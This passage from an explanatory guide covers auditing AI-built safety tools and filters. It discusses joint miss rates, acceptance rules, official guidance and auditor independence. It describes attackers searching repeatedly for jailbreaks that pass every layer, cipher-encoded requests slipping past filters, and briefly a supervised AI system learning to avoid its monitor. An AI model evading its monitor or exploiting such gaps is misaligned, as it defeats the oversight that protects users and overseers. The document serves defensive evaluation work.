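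Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by reasoning from published research without running experiments, and they call the analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. Their table and text also differ in three places. In the table, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They list the effect of capability jumps on Scientist AI as unclear in the table but call it a failure in the text. Using the verdicts in the text would raise the count to 30 failures, with two unclear.

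A mark means only that a technique has a "non-negligible chance" of failing under that condition. Two techniques with the same mark don't necessarily fail together. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing when models deceive, both fail in 1% of those cases. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and adversarial testing, so it doesn't estimate how often a safety tool and a supervised system fail together. An auditor can still use the method to list conditions that might make both fail, then write test cases for them.

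### When an attacker searches for the overlap

Critics of this kind of analysis object that an intelligent attacker can make independent defences fail together. The attacker keeps trying requests until one gets past every layer, rather than sending a random sample.

If each new attempt has a 1.5% chance of getting past both the system and the unrelated tool, an attacker has a 78% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. With the related tool, the joint miss rate is 4% and the chance rises to 98%. Lower overlap therefore delays the first success, which takes 67 attempts on average instead of 25. But an attacker who learns from each refusal will need fewer attempts, and can reuse or publish a request that works. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The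 supervised system could also act as an attacker if it learned to avoid its monitor.

The objection is correct about determined attackers, and an auditor should never present a joint miss rate from a fixed test as a determined attacker's chance of success. But many failures involve no attacker. A customer may word a harmful question indirectly without thinking about the filter, and a coding agent may delete the wrong files by mistake. For these failures, the upper end of the interval for the joint miss rate is still a useful bound if real traffic resembles the test. A large overlap in misses on ordinary requests also makes an attacker's search easier.

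For deliberate attacks, the audit needs to measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its example, a hypothetical developer has red-teamers attack the safeguards to estimate this effort, then enters the estimate into a model of how far the extra effort would discourage real misuse. After release, continuous testing or rewards for reported jailbreaks show whether the risk is growing. A result like Anthropic's, one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, could go into this kind of model of misuse.

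### What official guidance covers

The most recent international guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), doesn't cover tests of safety tools. It comes from NAAIMES, a network of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, and advises outside evaluators on automated tests of what models can do. It excludes tests of safeguards, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. A US draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also concerns benchmarks for language models.

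Some of the advice in NAAIMES also applies here. It recommends checking a model grader against human labels on a representative sample, weighing a model grader against a rule-based one, and keeping full logs of both the tested model and the grader, including versions and settings. Its rule of thumb for dividing test cases needs more care. It assigns 70–80% of the cases to tuning the test procedure and 20–30% to the final result, so 1,000 harmful cases would leave only 200 to 300 for the final test. Even with no joint misses in those cases, the upper bound on the joint miss rate would be 1% to 1.5%.

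AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, deals directly with safeguards against misuse. It sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards.
3. Collect evidence that they work, with outsiders either gathering it or assessing it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down the justification.

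In the third step, developers may test the safeguards together or one at a time. Separate tests can't measure the joint miss rate, so a client that relies on this process should ask for a joint test. The developer also chooses the requirements, so the client needs its own acceptance rule.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. It lists ways of verifying such oversight among its research priorities, so official guidance on AI-built tools may take some time.

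### A sample acceptance rule

The client should fix the rule before anyone sees the results. A bank might accept a tool only if it meets all of these conditions on cases that the developer has never seen, at the threshold the bank will use:

1. The 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate is below 2.5%, from at least 1,000 harmful requests that match real traffic.
2. The same bound is below 5% in every named group of at least 100 harmful requests. With 100 requests, this allows one joint miss.
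3. The 95% upper bound on added false alarms is below 3.5%, from at least 5,000 harmless requests.
4. People have checked every apparent joint miss and a random sample of the other results.
5. The build review has left no serious flaw unresolved.

The limits should depend on how much harm the bank can absorb. With 1,000 harmful requests a month, a joint miss rate of 2.5% means 25 failures a month. If a single failure would be disastrous, the limit might be 0.1%, and the test would need about 3,000 harmful requests with no joint misses.

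Applied to the example, the rule gives these results:

| Option | Joint misses in 1,000 | Upper bound | Joint misses in 100 cipher requests | Added false alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related tool | 40 | 5.2% | 36 | 1.0% | Fails 1 and 2 |
| Unrelated tool | 15 | 2.3% | 9 | 3.0% | Fails 2 |
| Both tools | 6 | 1.2% | 5 | 4.0% | Fails 2 and 3 |
| Related tool and cipher program | 4 | 0.9% | 0 | 1.4% | Meets 1 to 3 |

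The unrelated tool meets the overall limit but still lets through 9% of the cipher requests, because the system answers so many of them. An attacker who noticed this could send only cipher requests. The last row is only a forecast, since the auditor found the cipher problem in these same requests. Before accepting that option, the bank should test it on new requests, including encodings that the program's author hasn't seen.

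The rule should also cover partial failures. For instance, if a tool fails on only one group, the bank could have staff handle that group's cases until a retest and use the tool for everything else.

### What goes into the audit report

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, recommends that every evaluation report give its purpose, method, the exact system tested, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. For an AI-built safety tool, that means:

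- the decision that the audit is meant to inform, and the acceptance rule with the date when the client fixed it
- the versions, prompts and settings of both the tool and the supervised system
- the lineage table, including the rows marked *unknown*
- the findings of the build review, and any records that the auditor could not see
- where the test cases came from, who labelled them, and how often any model grader agreed with people
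- the joint and conditional miss rates and the added false alarms, overall and for each group, with intervals
- the list of shared blind spots
- the effort that attackers spent, and what they found
- the changes that would require a retest
- who paid for the audit, and the auditor's other ties to the developer or the client

Some of this information would help attackers, especially a list of shared blind spots, which they could use almost as instructions. ISED suggests different versions for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer. The public version could give the overall rates and test conditions without describing the blind spots. The client needs to know which kinds of case the tool handles poorly, but not the exact prompts. The developer needs examples to fix the problem, and those examples then become part of the development cases.

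### Who can audit independently

An independent auditor took no part in building the tool, sells neither of the two systems, and receives the same fee whatever the result. Government institutes can meet these conditions, and in July 2026 one of them, AISI, published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of leading AI companies. But a bank that buys a filter for its chatbot probably can't count on such an institute to test the filter.

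Commercial evaluators and university teams are more realistic options, but hiring an outside firm doesn't guarantee an independent verdict. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some outside assessments mainly provide specialist tests or extra staff during busy periods, rather than checking a developer's safety claims. A client who sees an outside firm named in a vendor's report should ask what the vendor hired it to do.

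The client's own staff can also run the joint test, since they have access to the supervised system and its real traffic. They should report to someone other than the manager who chose the tool. They may need outside help with the build review, which takes different skills. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues note in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) that few resources for evaluating AI cover both how developers build a system and what results it produces.

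An auditor with no financial ties to the developer can still depend on the developer's models. The auditor should therefore also list its own graders and test generators in the lineage table, and have people label the cases that decide whether the tool passes.
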